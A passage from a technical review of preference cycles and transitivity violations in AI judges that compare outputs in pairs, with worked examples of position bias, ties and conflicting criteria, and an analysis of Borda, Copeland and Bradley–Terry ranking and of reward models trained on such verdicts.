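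No judge produced a strict cycle on either set of texts. The rate of transitivity violations caused by ties ranged from 3.6% of triples for Ministral 3 14B to 29.3% for Gemma 3 4B, both on the essays. In most of these violations, A tied with B and B tied with C, but A and C did not tie. Brocai and Becker point out that this can be reasonable when only the gap between A and C is large enough to detect.

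A judge that produced no cycles in these tests may still produce them. Brocai and Becker don't give the number of triples, but their percentages fit 243 for the passages and 225 for the essays. With samples of that size, a judge with a true cycle rate of about 1.3% would still have a 5% chance of producing no cycles. Counting reversals as ties also leaves few opportunities for a strict cycle. Gemma 3 4B gave the same verdict in both orders on only 22% of the passage pairs. A strict cycle needs three such verdicts, and if they occurred independently, only two or three of the 243 triples would have them.

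The argument for tolerating inconsistency starts from the Bradley–Terry model. The four-candidate example has majorities of 55% and 95%. If the model gives one text a 55% chance of beating another, reversing the verdict changes the log-likelihood by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If the chance is 95%, the change is ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, which is nearly 15 times as large. A reversal between close candidates is therefore weak evidence against the judge and has little effect on the overall ranking.

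Most reversals also occur in close pairs. Excluding Gemma 3 4B, the judges gave the same verdict in both orders on 57% to 78% of the closest quarter of pairs and 84% to 97% of the quarter with the widest gaps. A consistency score that weights all pairs equally therefore depends mostly on the pairs that affect the ranking least.

Brocai and Becker simulated judges that all agreed with simulated humans on exactly 60% of pairs but differed in whether their errors fell mostly on close or distant pairs. Judges that made more errors on distant pairs recovered a much worse ranking. The differences between judges shrank in simulations with higher agreement.

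Brocai and Becker measured how closely each real judge's ranking matched the human one, then correlated this accuracy with several kinds of consistency. Consistency on the most distant pairs correlated with accuracy at +0.897. The share of non-transitive triples correlated at −0.608, which was not statistically significant after correction for testing five measures (p = 0.174). They conclude that intransitivity is too noisy to be a good basis for choosing a judge.

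The data don't rule out a useful relationship between a judge's violation rate and the accuracy of its ranking. The correlation of −0.608 is fairly large, but it rests on only 12 points, from six judges measured twice. Its p-value was about 0.04 before the correction multiplied it by four. The correlation is −0.54 for the passages alone and −0.77 for the essays alone, with six points each. The results for Gemma 3 4B do support the view that the relationship isn't useful. On the passages, it had far more violations than GPT-5.4 nano (27.2% against 10.7%), but its ranking correlated with the human ranking almost as strongly (0.676 against 0.691).

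The result also can't show how strict cycles relate to accuracy, because every judge had a strict cycle rate of zero. Brocai and Becker tested only whether indecision harms a ranking, and their data suggest that a judge can be indecisive about close pairs and still put a wide range of texts in roughly the right order.

A best-of-n system has to pick one winner, usually from outputs by the same model on the same prompt, which are likely to be much closer in quality than 200 randomly chosen texts. Even a judge that reliably rejects the weak outputs must still choose among the strong ones, and inconsistency affects those verdicts most. In the four-candidate example, every candidate loses to at least one other, but changing one close pair, by raising B's win share against A from 0.45 to 0.55, would make B a Condorcet winner.

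If the best outputs are almost equally good, choosing the wrong one does little harm. But a judge may find two outputs hard to separate when the difference matters, as with two similar solutions of which only one is correct. Brocai and Becker expect close pairs to matter more as judges improve, and on leaderboards where the top models perform almost equally well. Their findings are a good reason not to reject a judge solely because of its ties when the goal is a broad ranking, but they give little evidence that it will choose the right winner when the top outputs are hard to separate.

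### What explains the different rates

The table puts the main results side by side. Except where it says otherwise, the judge had to choose a winner.

| Study | Judges | Candidates | Ties and order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 3 answers to each of 805 instructions | Average of both orders | 4.0–8.4% of instructions with near-ties, 0.2–2.9% without |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Same | Same | 20.9–22.9% with near-ties, 0.2–2.0% without |
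| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 20 models, averaged over the instructions | Average of both orders | No strict cycles |
| Gupta and Kumar | Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Mistral Small 3.1, GPT-4o mini | 8 summaries of each of 30 documents | One order, no ties | 0.8–4.1% of triples, 33–67% of documents |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | GPT-4o, Llama 4 Scout, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Sets of 3 answers to a question | No ties, order check not stated | 4.7%, 12.2% and 15.3%, possibly of "testable" triples only |
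| Zarei and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS-120b, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4 summaries of each of 200 articles | Only triples with the same verdicts in both orders | 0–1.7% of those triples |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Max | 7 answers to each question | Reversals count as ties | 68% of answers in a non-transitive component |
| Brocai and Becker | GPT-5.4 nano and mini, Ministral 3 3B and 14B, Gemma 3 4B and 12B | 200 passages and 200 essays | Reversals count as ties | No strict cycles, 3.6–29.3% of triples with tie-driven violations |

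The rates differ between studies mostly because the studies define them differently. For the close rivals in Xu and colleagues' data, changing the definition raises the rate from 0.5% to 8.4% with the same judge and the same verdicts. Counting by document instead of by triple has a similar effect in Gupta and Kumar's data. Readers can therefore use different rows of the table to compare judges' consistency only if the studies counted cycles in the same way.

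A judge that scores each output separately can also produce cycles, depending on how its scores are turned into a verdict. A model gives a probability to every possible score, and Wang and colleagues compared several ways to use these probabilities. One way is to pick the output that would more often get the higher score if the judge scored both repeatedly. Suppose that, on a scale from 1 to 9, A is equally likely to score 2, 4 or 9, B to score 1, 6 or 8, and C to score 3, 5 or 7. Then A scores higher than B in five of the nine combinations, B scores higher than C in five, and C scores higher than A in five, which makes a cycle. Comparing average scores gives a three-way tie instead, because each average is 5.

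Judges are easier to compare within a study, where the method is the same for all of them. They differ most in tie-driven violations. Gemma 3 4B had about eight times as many of these on the essays as Ministral 3 14B, and nearly all of GPT-3.5-Turbo's violations disappeared when Xu and colleagues removed the near-ties. Differences in strict cycle rates are less consistent. Mistral Small's rate was about five times Llama's on coherence, but the two were almost equal on fluency, at 3.4% and 3.3%.

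The evidence that stronger judges produce fewer cycles is mixed. In Brocai and Becker's study, the larger model in each family had fewer violations on both sets of texts, but all the violations involved ties. In Zarei and colleagues' study, GPT-OSS-120b reversed its verdicts least often, yet it produced 10 of the 13 strict cycles. This may be because a judge less affected by order gives firm verdicts on more of the close triples, where cycles are most likely. The numbers are too small to confirm this.

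The newest judges in the table, GPT-5.4 nano and mini, are both small models. Brocai and Becker chose small judges because larger ones reached a ceiling on these texts, which left too little variation to study. Measuring how often the largest current models produce cycles would therefore require closer or harder comparisons, such as several strong answers to the same difficult prompt. The tests would also need to report how often the judge produces no Condorcet winner, since the share of triples that form cycles doesn't show whether the best candidate is in one.

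## Why do judges produce cycles?

Cycles can come from random error, position bias, criteria that favour different outputs, and the way a study handles ties. These causes are hard to tell apart because they all have the most effect when the outputs are close in quality. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo's violations of transitivity peaked among models with similar win rates, a pattern that any of these causes would produce.

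### Random error

Suppose that, under the Bradley–Terry model, A has a 55% chance of beating B and B has a 55% chance of beating C. A judge that compares each pair once will produce a cycle 24% of the time, almost as often as one that picks at random. If both chances are 90%, the figure falls to 2%.

A cycle can run from A to B to C and back, or the other way round. Under Bradley–Terry, the two directions are equally likely. If the candidates have strengths a, b and c, and A beats B with probability a/(a + b), each direction has probability

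abc / [(a + b)(b + c)(c + a)]

So if a judge compares the same three outputs many times and nearly all its cycles run in the same direction, noise around a single Bradley–Terry ranking is not the cause. If the win shares in the four-candidate example were a judge's probabilities on one prompt, the judge would show this pattern, producing the cycle from A to B to C in 29% of attempts and the reverse cycle in 1%.

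Zarei and colleagues measured random error by sending each prompt to their judges three times. Between runs, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 changed about 2% to 4% of their verdicts, while the two reasoning models, GPT-5 mini and GPT-OSS-120b, changed 11% to 15%. If every verdict has the same chance ε of being wrong, two runs disagree on 2ε(1 − ε) of verdicts, which is twice the cycle rate derived earlier. The reasoning models would then produce cycles in about 6% to 7% of triples. That estimate is probably too high, because judges seldom rank the worst output in a triple above the best. Still, random error could account for many of such models' cycles.

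Some errors repeat from run to run. When Zarei and colleagues allowed ties but left the rest of the prompt unchanged, GPT-4o mini reversed up to 24% of the verdicts in which it still chose a winner. Rerunning an identical prompt would make many of these verdicts look more stable than they are.

### Position bias

Suppose C, B and A deserve scores of 8, 7 and 6, and the judge adds 1.5 points to whichever output it sees first. If it sees A before B, A wins by 7.5 to 7. If it sees B before C, B wins by 8.5 to 8. But C beats A in either order, because 1.5 points can't make up a gap of 2. This is a cycle, even though the judge has a clear ranking and a constant bias. If the order of each pair is random, this happens a quarter of the time. If the bonus is less than 1 point, it never happens.

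Some studies collect verdicts on each pair in both orders and count contradictions between the two as cycles. *Who can we trust?* reports an average cycle rate of 0.44 when judges compare how engaging six replies to the same dialogue are. With six candidates, at most 8 of the 20 triples can be strict cycles, a rate of 0.40, so contradictions between the two orders must be adding to the count.

A constant bonus for one position should largely cancel out when researchers show each pair in both orders and average the judge's probabilities. In Xu and colleagues' data, averaging over both orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's violations by 17% to 44% compared with showing each pair in a random order, with the smallest reduction for the close rivals. Averaging also reduces random error, so position bias may account for fewer of the violations than these figures suggest.

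Even after averaging, violations became more common as the position difference increased. The position difference is the sum, over the three pairs, of how much the judge's probability for an output changes when the two outputs swap places. The correlation doesn't show that position bias causes the remaining violations. Position may affect a judge's choice more when little else distinguishes the outputs, in which case a large position difference would indicate a close comparison. Zarei and colleagues favour this explanation, although the pairs on which their judges reversed were hardly more similar in content than the rest.

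They also found that the favoured position depends on the layout of the prompt. In seven of their eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first-placed summary in both orders on 52% of pairs and the second-placed summary in both orders on 1%. With the article last, the figures were 7% and 26%.

Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias is not the only cause of cycles, because some remain when the order has no effect on any of the three preferences. With their standard prompt, the only evidence for this is the single instruction mentioned earlier, which could easily be chance. When the judge also had to reason and follow a checklist, 5 of the 268 instructions unaffected by order had cycles. This is better evidence, but it also suggests that cycles unaffected by order are rare.

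### Several criteria

A judge can also produce a cycle without making any mistakes if it compares outputs on several criteria and picks the one that wins on most of them. The table gives scores out of 10 for three outputs.

| | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 6 |

A beats B on accuracy and clarity, B beats C on accuracy and brevity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. This is Condorcet's paradox with criteria in place of voters. The cycle doesn't depend on the three totals being equal, because raising A's accuracy to 10 would give A the highest total without changing any verdict.

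*TAME* (2026) uses the same pattern of scores to show what can go wrong in a self-improvement loop, where a system keeps proposing new versions and a rule decides whether to accept each one. A rule that accepts a version when it scores higher on most criteria could replace B with A, A with C and C with B forever without raising the average score.

People also produce cycles this way. In 1954, the mathematician Kenneth May reported an experiment in which 62 students chose between three imaginary marriage partners, who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. As in the table, each partner beat one of the others on two of the three qualities. The choices of 17 students formed a cycle, and all 17 cycles ran in the direction that results from picking whichever partner is better on two of the three qualities, whereas noise would have produced cycles in both directions.

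In 1969, Amos Tversky found preference cycles among five gambles that differed on only two criteria, the chance of winning and the prize. They ran from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00, in steps of 1/24 and 25 cents. Participants tended to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, where the chances looked about the same, but the better chance when comparing the two extremes. Tversky selected the eight participants because a preliminary session suggested that they would behave this way, so the experiment can't show how common such cycles are. A model judge might similarly choose the clearer of two answers unless the difference in accuracy is too large to ignore.

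If conflicting criteria cause cycles in model judges, judging each criterion separately may help. *Back to Blackwell* (2026) tested this on 100 prompts, each with a checklist of requirements and several answers from Qwen2.5-7B. The judge either read the whole checklist and gave an overall preference, or compared the answers on each item independently. Judging items separately reduced the share of prompts with a cycle and the share with no Condorcet winner, but eliminated neither. This fits the explanation but doesn't confirm it, because combining many separate judgements also averages out random error.

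Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo a checklist but still asked for one overall verdict. Violations for the close rivals fell from 68 to 64 out of 805, and the number of cycles without near-ties stayed at 23. They read the small drop as a sign that the judge's unstated criteria conflict, but a drop of four could easily be noise.

*Voting with the Graph* gives accuracy and creativity as an example of criteria that could produce genuine cycles. A developer who treats such a cycle as an error and removes verdicts until a ranking appears is in effect deciding which criterion matters more.

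### Ties and coarse scales

A coarse scoring scale alone does not violate transitivity. If a judge scores each output separately on a scale of 1 to 5 and gives three of them a 4, all three tie. Violations arise when small differences count as ties, as in the earlier example with scores of 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8.

According to *TrustJudge*, an output can get the higher score but lose the direct comparison because the scoring scale is coarse, whereas most violations of transitivity come from ties. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, using the judge's probabilities to settle would-be ties reduced violations from 15.2% to 4.4%. Brocai and Becker cite a 2026 study in which 85% to 90% of violations involved ties.

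But the baseline in *TrustJudge* also records a tie when swapping the order of two outputs reverses the judge's choice, so some of the violations the paper attributes to ties come from position bias. A judge that always chose the first output would produce a tie on every pair under this rule and never violate transitivity. Violations appear when position decides some pairs in a triple and quality decides the others.

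Rounding can also hide a preference. Wang and colleagues compared answers by GPT-4o's average score, rounded to the nearest whole number. On a 9-point scale, 16% of pairs tied, compared with 3% on a 99-point scale. The unrounded averages identified the better answer in 67% of the ties on the 9-point scale, which means rounding had hidden a difference in many of those pairs.

Letting the judge declare a tie can also change its verdicts on pairs where it still picks a winner. When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 declared a tie on only one of Zarei and colleagues' 1,200 pairs, yet the share of pairs on which its choice depended on position rose from 53% to 70%.

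### Reasoning and stronger judges

Asking a judge to reason step by step before answering increased violations in two studies. For Xu and colleagues' close rivals, the table gives the share of instructions with a violation, counting near-ties. For Wang and colleagues, it gives the share of triples with a violation.

| Study | Judge | Combining the orders | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
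| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Average probabilities | 8.4% | 19.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Combine verdicts | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Average probabilities | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Combine verdicts | 21.8% | 23.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Average probabilities | 2.3% | 4.0% |

The increase is surprising in Xu and colleagues' data, because reasoning also made the judge less sensitive to order. With reasoning, all three preferences stayed the same after the swap on 301 instructions, up from 217. Wang and colleagues' results on position bias are mixed. For GPT-4o's choices between two answers on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, reasoning reduced the average gap between the two orders from 0.132 to 0.108. But the average squared gap, which gives more weight to large gaps, rose from 0.056 to 0.100, because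 complete reversals became more common even as small effects of order became less so.

One likely cause is that reasoning makes the judge's probabilities more extreme. Suppose a judge gives A a probability of 0.8 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. The average is 0.6, so A wins. If reasoning pushes these figures close to 1 and 0, the average is close to 0.5, and tiny differences decide the verdict. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's probabilities were much more concentrated on one answer after reasoning.

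Xu and colleagues suggest instead that reasoning brings out the judge's own criteria, which may conflict with a checklist. Their data fit the first explanation better. When the judge reasoned without a checklist, 46 of the 47 cycles without near-ties occurred on instructions where order changed at least one preference. If conflicting criteria were the main cause, more of these cycles should have occurred on the 301 instructions that order didn't affect.

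Stronger judges usually violate transitivity less often, as GPT-4o does compared with Llama 3.1 8B in the table. *Who can we trust?* estimated the reliability of eight small judges from their verdicts alone. Judges with higher estimates tended to produce fewer cycles (a correlation of about 0.9) and to agree more with human scores (about 0.7). The cycle rates seem to include cases where a judge contradicted itself when the order of the two outputs was swapped, so the first correlation may partly reflect differences in position bias.

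More capable judges are not always more consistent. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest cycle rate in *LFQA-HP-1M*, about three times GPT-4o's, and the study that Brocai and Becker cite found that inconsistency did not fall steadily as judges became more capable. This would make sense if capability mainly reduces random error and position bias. A more capable judge would still produce a cycle for the three outputs in the table of criteria if it preferred whichever output in each pair was better on most criteria.

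### Stable cycles and changing preferences

Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober challenged the human evidence in 2011. They argued that a person whose choices form a cycle over many repetitions may have a consistent ranking at every moment but switch between rankings over time. Someone who switches evenly between the three rankings in Condorcet's paradox will choose A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. They tested this using the limit on win shares from the first section, which any mixture of rankings must satisfy. Most of the data they examined, including those from experiments modelled on Tversky's, were compatible with such a mixture.

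Passing this test doesn't prove that someone's preferences are transitive. A person with a stable cycle who makes random mistakes on a third of choices would have the same win shares as the person who switches between rankings. A failure too large to be explained by sampling error is more informative.

Chawla and colleagues make a similar case for language models, suggesting that they acquire several rankings by learning from text written by millions of people with incompatible values, and from many annotators' feedback. Values can't be the whole explanation, though, because some models also seemed to use several rankings for questions of fact. The fitted mixture had the equivalent of about 4.5 equally weighted rankings for Qwen 2.5 14B's answers about the half-lives of isotopes, and almost five for OLMo 3 7B's answers about the populations of US cities. Gemma 3 12B needed only one for each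 task. A model might switch between rules of thumb when it hasn't learned the answer, which would have the same effect.

An experiment could separate these possibilities for a model judge. It would take several strong answers to one prompt and compare every pair many times, in both orders and with several wordings. The results would distinguish three cases:

- If the win shares fit a single ranking with noise, cycles among individual verdicts should run in both directions about equally often.
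- If the majorities form a cycle but stay within the limit, a mixture of rankings could explain them.
- If the win shares clearly exceed the limit, some of the circularity must come from the judge's individual comparisons.

The number of repetitions needed depends on how strong the cycle is. If each candidate in a three-way cycle wins 75% of its verdicts against the next, about 36 verdicts per pair would put the result two standard errors above the limit. At 70%, it would take about 250, or 2,500 calls to the judge per prompt to compare all ten pairs of five answers. Researchers could save money by first looking for prompts with cycles and repeating only those, but they would have to leave the original verdicts out of the test because some of those cycles could have appeared by chance.

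Nobody appears to have run this experiment on AI outputs. Chawla and colleagues came closest, but their items were jokes, moral dilemmas, cities and isotopes, and they tested for strong stochastic transitivity rather than cycles. Zarei and colleagues repeated comparisons of real summaries but measured how many verdicts changed, not whether the same cycles recurred. Their 50 repeated articles contain only 200 triples per judge, so a cycle rate of 2% would give them about four cycles to track.

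## Which candidate does a full round-robin choose under Borda, Copeland and Bradley–Terry scoring?

If a judge compares every pair in the four-candidate example, Borda and Bradley–Terry scoring both choose C, while Copeland scoring leaves A and B tied for first. The results differ on the same verdicts because Copeland scoring counts only who won each pairing, while the other two also count the margin of each win.

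### The three scores

The Borda score is the sum of a candidate's win shares. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed it for elections in the eighteenth century. In his version, each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate earns a point for every rival ranked below it. Averaging those points over the voters gives the sum of win shares.

The Copeland score (the number of opponents a candidate beats) usually counts a tie as half a win.

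Under the Bradley–Terry model, candidate i, with strength s_i, beats candidate j with probability

p_ij = 1/(1 + e^−(s_i − s_j))

These strengths are the logarithms of the a, b and c used earlier. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed verdicts most likely. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023), Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1928 to rate chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, uses it to rank language models. LMArena's scores look like Elo ratings but are rescaled Bradley–Terry strengths (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026, *Leaderboard Hacking*).

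The example gives these results:

| | Borda score | Copeland score | Bradley–Terry strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1.85 | 1 | 0.36 |
| B | 1.55 | 2 | 0.05 |
| D | 1.45 | 1 | −0.05 |
| A | 1.15 | 2 | −0.36 |

C has the highest Borda score even though it loses to both B and D, because its 0.95 against A supplies more than half of that score. A has the lowest Borda score but ties with B for first under Copeland, because it wins two pairings narrowly and loses the third heavily. A wins the tie if it is broken by their direct comparison, and B wins if it is broken by Borda score. A, B or C can therefore win the same round-robin, depending on the scoring rule and the tie-break.

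### Why Bradley–Terry ranks candidates as Borda does

Suppose the judge gives m verdicts on every pair, and i wins w_ij of its verdicts against j. The log-likelihood is the sum of w_ij ln p_ij over all ordered pairs. Setting its derivative with respect to s_i to zero gives

Σ_j w_ij = m Σ_j p_ij

The left side is the number of verdicts i won, and the right side is its expected number of wins under the model. Dividing both by m shows that i's predicted win probabilities add up to its Borda score.

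Suppose i is stronger than k. The model then gives i a better chance than k of beating any other candidate, and a better than even chance of beating k. The predicted probabilities for i add up to more than those for k, so i has a higher Borda score. By the same argument, equal strengths give equal Borda scores, so Bradley–Terry and Borda always produce the same ranking.

In the example, the fitted model predicts that C will beat A, B and D with probabilities 0.67, 0.58 and 0.60. C's actual win shares are 0.95, 0.45 and 0.45. Both sets add up to 1.85, as they must, but the model makes C the favourite against B and D, which both beat it.

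Cycles can't be detected from the fitted Bradley–Terry strengths. Hamilton and colleagues describe an argument in which one verdict from each of the three pairings in a cycle is reversed. Each candidate gains one win and loses another, so the win totals stay the same, and so do the strengths.

This can remove the cycles from the example. If we reverse 15 of the 100 verdicts in each pairing of the cycle A, B, C, and another 15 in each pairing of the cycle A, D, C, then C beats A by 65 to 35 and beats B and D by 60 to 40. B beats A by 60 to 40 and D by 55 to 45, and D beats A by 60 to 40. C is now a Condorcet winner, and the majorities fit the ranking C, B, D, A. Yet every Borda score and Bradley–Terry strength is unchanged, so a reader who sees only the strengths can't tell which of the two tables they came from.

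The fitted model gives a third table with the same totals. *To stay discovered* (2018) shows that, among tables with the same totals, the one with the highest entropy has the Bradley–Terry form. Roughly, the win shares in that table are as close to one half as the totals allow.

The proof assumes that finite strengths exist. Hamilton and colleagues give the condition that, however the candidates are divided into two groups, each group must have won at least one verdict against the other. A candidate that never loses a verdict violates this condition, and raising its strength always improves the fit. A common remedy is to penalise large strengths, which keeps the order the same as Borda's. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* instead ranks candidates by their average predicted chance of winning against the rest of the field, which also gives the same order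 as win totals when every pair meets equally often. If some pairs meet more often than others, Bradley–Terry and Borda can disagree.

### When the choice of score matters

When the judge gives one strict verdict per pair, every win share is 0 or 1. The Borda and Copeland scores then both equal the number of wins, and Bradley–Terry gives the same order. If the judge in the example gave only the majority verdict on each pair, all three methods would leave A and B tied.

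Asking about each pair in both orders doesn't change this, as long as the judge always picks a winner. Two wins count as a full win under either score, and a split counts as half. *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025) ranks texts this way, averaging the two orders and adding up the results as a Copeland score. It counts a win as 1 and a loss as −1, so a judge that made no errors would give N texts the scores N − 1, N − 3, and so on down to −(N − 1). The distance between the actual scores and that sequence helps to estimate the judge's error rate.

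With three verdicts per pair, the scoring methods can choose different winners. Among four candidates, A could beat each of the others by two verdicts to one, for a Borda score of 2.0. If B wins all three of its verdicts against both C and D, it scores 2.33 and wins under Borda, while A wins under Copeland because it beats every other candidate. The same can happen when a developer pools verdicts over prompts or judges, or uses the judge's probabilities as win shares.

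Borda and Copeland cannot disagree if the win shares satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, the condition that Chawla and colleagues tested. Then the winner of any pairing does at least as well as the loser against every third candidate, so it also has the higher Borda score. So when the two rankings conflict, the observed shares don't fit a single ranking with ordinary noise, although too few verdicts per pair could also cause the conflict.

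Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, found that 72 ranking methods, including Borda, Copeland and Bradley–Terry, agreed closely. The methods ranked 20 models by their results on four sets of 30 competition mathematics problems, with 80 attempts at each problem. Depending on the problem set, the rankings had an average Kendall's τ of 0.93 to 0.95 with the ranking by accuracy, and 19 to 34 methods matched it exactly.

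This is weak evidence about judges, because right-or-wrong answers leave little room for cycles. If a model wins when it is right and its opponent is wrong, then over all the attempts its wins minus its opponent's wins equal the difference in their numbers of correct answers. The pooled majorities therefore follow accuracy and can't form a cycle. If shared successes and shared failures count as ties worth half a win, the Borda scores follow accuracy too. Bradley–Terry can still rank models differently from accuracy if the fit leaves out the ties, as Hariri and colleagues show with a counterexample, because some pairs then have more verdicts than others, which breaks the equivalence with Borda.

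### What each rule guarantees

Copeland scoring selects the Condorcet winner if there is one, because that candidate beats all n − 1 opponents and everyone else loses at least once. When there is no Condorcet winner and no pairing is tied, the Copeland winner still comes from the top cycle. If the top cycle has k candidates, each of them beats all n − k candidates outside it, while a candidate outside it can beat at most n − k − 1.

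A Condorcet winner may not get the highest Borda score, but it never gets the lowest. The Borda scores of n candidates always average (n − 1)/2, because the two candidates' shares of the verdicts in each pairing add up to 1. A Condorcet winner gets more than half the verdicts in every pairing, so its score is above average. By the same reasoning, a candidate that loses every pairing never has the highest Borda score.

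Borda never ranks a Condorcet winner last, but it can rank one second to last. Suppose one of ten candidates wins 0.51 of the verdicts against each of the others. Eight others tie among themselves and win every verdict against the tenth. The Condorcet winner scores 4.59, the eight score 4.99 each, and the tenth scores 0.49. Borda ranks the only unbeaten candidate ninth because it won just 0.51 of the verdicts against the weakest candidate, while the eight won all of theirs.

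If one of n candidates has a win share above 1 − 1/n against every opponent, it is certain to have the highest Borda score, because any rival earns less than 1/n of a point against it and at most n − 2 points against everyone else. The threshold is 75% with four candidates and 87.5% with eight. Among several strong answers to the same prompt, few are likely to exceed it.

A different kind of guarantee concerns the quality of the winner. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, assume that each voter values each candidate between 0 and 1 and compares candidates with Bradley–Terry noise. A parameter β sets how strongly differences in value affect the choice. For a very large number of voters, they prove that the average value of the best candidate is at most

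β(1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β)

times that of the winner, under Borda and Copeland alike. With β = 5, a voter picks the better of two candidates 99.3% of the time when they differ by the full point, and the bound is about 5.1. Either rule could then choose a candidate worth only about a fifth as much as the best one. For large β, there are cases in which each rule does almost this badly.

The prompts behind a leaderboard can serve as the voters, so the result gives no reason to prefer either rule for its worst case. But it assumes that each voter's noisy choices reflect consistent values. No group of such voters could produce the win shares in the four-candidate example, because those shares exceed the limit for mixtures of rankings.

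### Should the size of a win count?

"Margin" can mean how often a candidate wins over repeated verdicts or different prompts. It can also mean the probability the judge assigns to a single verdict, which measures the judge's confidence. Borda scoring can use either margin, while Copeland scoring reduces both to a win or a loss.

The best argument for counting margins is that they carry information about quality. If two outputs are almost equally good, a judge's verdicts will split almost evenly, and the majority will be weak evidence of which is better. Suppose each share in the example comes from 100 independent verdicts. The Copeland scores depend on who wins the five close pairings, and even if the table gave the true shares, a repeat would produce the same five winners only about 36% of the time. By contrast, C's lead of 0.30 over B in Borda score is more than twice its standard error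 of about 0.13.

But a margin may reflect how easy a difference is to see rather than how much it matters. A judge might prefer C to A in 95% of verdicts because C is slightly tidier, but prefer B to C in only 55% because the judge often misses a serious error in C. C's Borda score would then gain more from its tidiness than it loses from the error.

Borda scores also depend on the judge's confidence, which can be badly calibrated. Suppose the shares in the example are one judge's probabilities on a single prompt, and a second judge has the same preferences but with all the log-odds multiplied by 3.5. Each 0.55 becomes 0.67, and the 0.95 becomes almost 1. C's Borda score falls to 1.66 and B's rises to 1.67, so B wins. The Copeland scores don't change. Reasoning before the verdict can have a similar effect, since it tends to make a judge's probabilities more extreme.

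When the probabilities fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, rescaling multiplies all the strengths by the same factor and keeps their order, as *Who can we trust?* explains. In the example, rescaling changes the winner because no set of strengths comes close to fitting the probabilities.

*Who can we trust?* also tests Borda against Copeland, although it doesn't present the comparison that way. For each of 100 news articles, eight small open models compared every pair of 16 summaries, in both orders, for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The paper fitted Bradley–Terry to the judges' probabilities ("soft") and to wins alone ("hard"). Because every pair was compared, a single judge's soft ranking is the same as its Borda ranking, and its hard ranking is the same as its Copeland ranking.

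Copeland agreed slightly better with human scores than Borda did for six of the eight judges. The largest gap in average rank correlation, where 100 is perfect agreement, was 36.1 against 33.2, for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter chat model. Borda was ahead for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, by at most 0.4. On coherence, judges with more cycles generally gained more from discarding the probabilities, though Mistral 7B was an exception.

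Pooling all eight judges reversed the result, with 49.4 for the soft version and 47.3 for the hard one. The paper suggests that individual judges' errors in confidence partly cancel out when pooled. If the hard version counts one vote per judge, as its formula implies, its pooled result is also a Borda score, based on votes. The comparison then shows only that probabilities were more useful than votes, not that Borda did better than Copeland.

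The same applies to the comparison by Xu and colleagues, who report that soft Bradley–Terry gives more accurate leaderboards than hard Bradley–Terry. Their hard version turns each judgement into a win, loss or tie but still counts how many instructions each model wins. Both versions therefore use margins across prompts, but only the soft one also uses the judge's confidence within a prompt. Together, the two studies support keeping a judge's probabilities when there are many prompts or several judges to average over. For a single judge and a single prompt, as in best-of-n selection, the evidence slightly favours counting only wins. That evidence comes from small judges, and a correlation over 16 summaries doesn't show how often each method found the best summary.

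As proved above, averaging each summary's win probabilities on a complete table must give the same ranking as soft Bradley–Terry on the same probabilities. This conflicts with another conclusion in *Who can we trust?*, which attributes Bradley–Terry's much higher score (45.3 against 36.1 for averaging, with Llama 3.1 8B) to the method's global ranking structure. Position bias is a likelier explanation, because the paper describes correcting for it only in the Bradley–Terry methods.

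### What reward models learn from the verdicts

Developers often train a reward model by fitting Bradley–Terry to verdicts, so its rewards are Bradley–Terry strengths. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that this training ranks outputs by Borda score when the verdicts depend on hidden context. Hidden context is anything that affects a verdict but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as which annotator gave it or which criterion they applied. With an AI judge, it could include the wording of the judging prompt or the choice of judge from a panel.

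The result holds under these conditions:

- The training data contain unlimited verdicts on pairs drawn uniformly at random from all the outputs.
- The order of presentation doesn't matter, so the two win shares in each pair add up to 1.
- The reward model can give any output any score, and training finds the scores that minimise the loss.
- The loss includes a penalty on large scores, or has a minimum without one.

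Real training meets these conditions only approximately, because data are limited and a neural network can't set each output's score independently. Randomising the order of presentation handles position bias, because the order then becomes part of the hidden context. In a small simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the learned scores closely followed the Borda scores.

They assume that the preferences within each context are consistent, but their proof uses only the win shares, so it also covers a judge whose preferences are cyclic on individual prompts. A reward model trained on the four-candidate example would give C the highest reward, and further training would steer a language model towards C, even though the judge prefers B to C and D to C in most verdicts.

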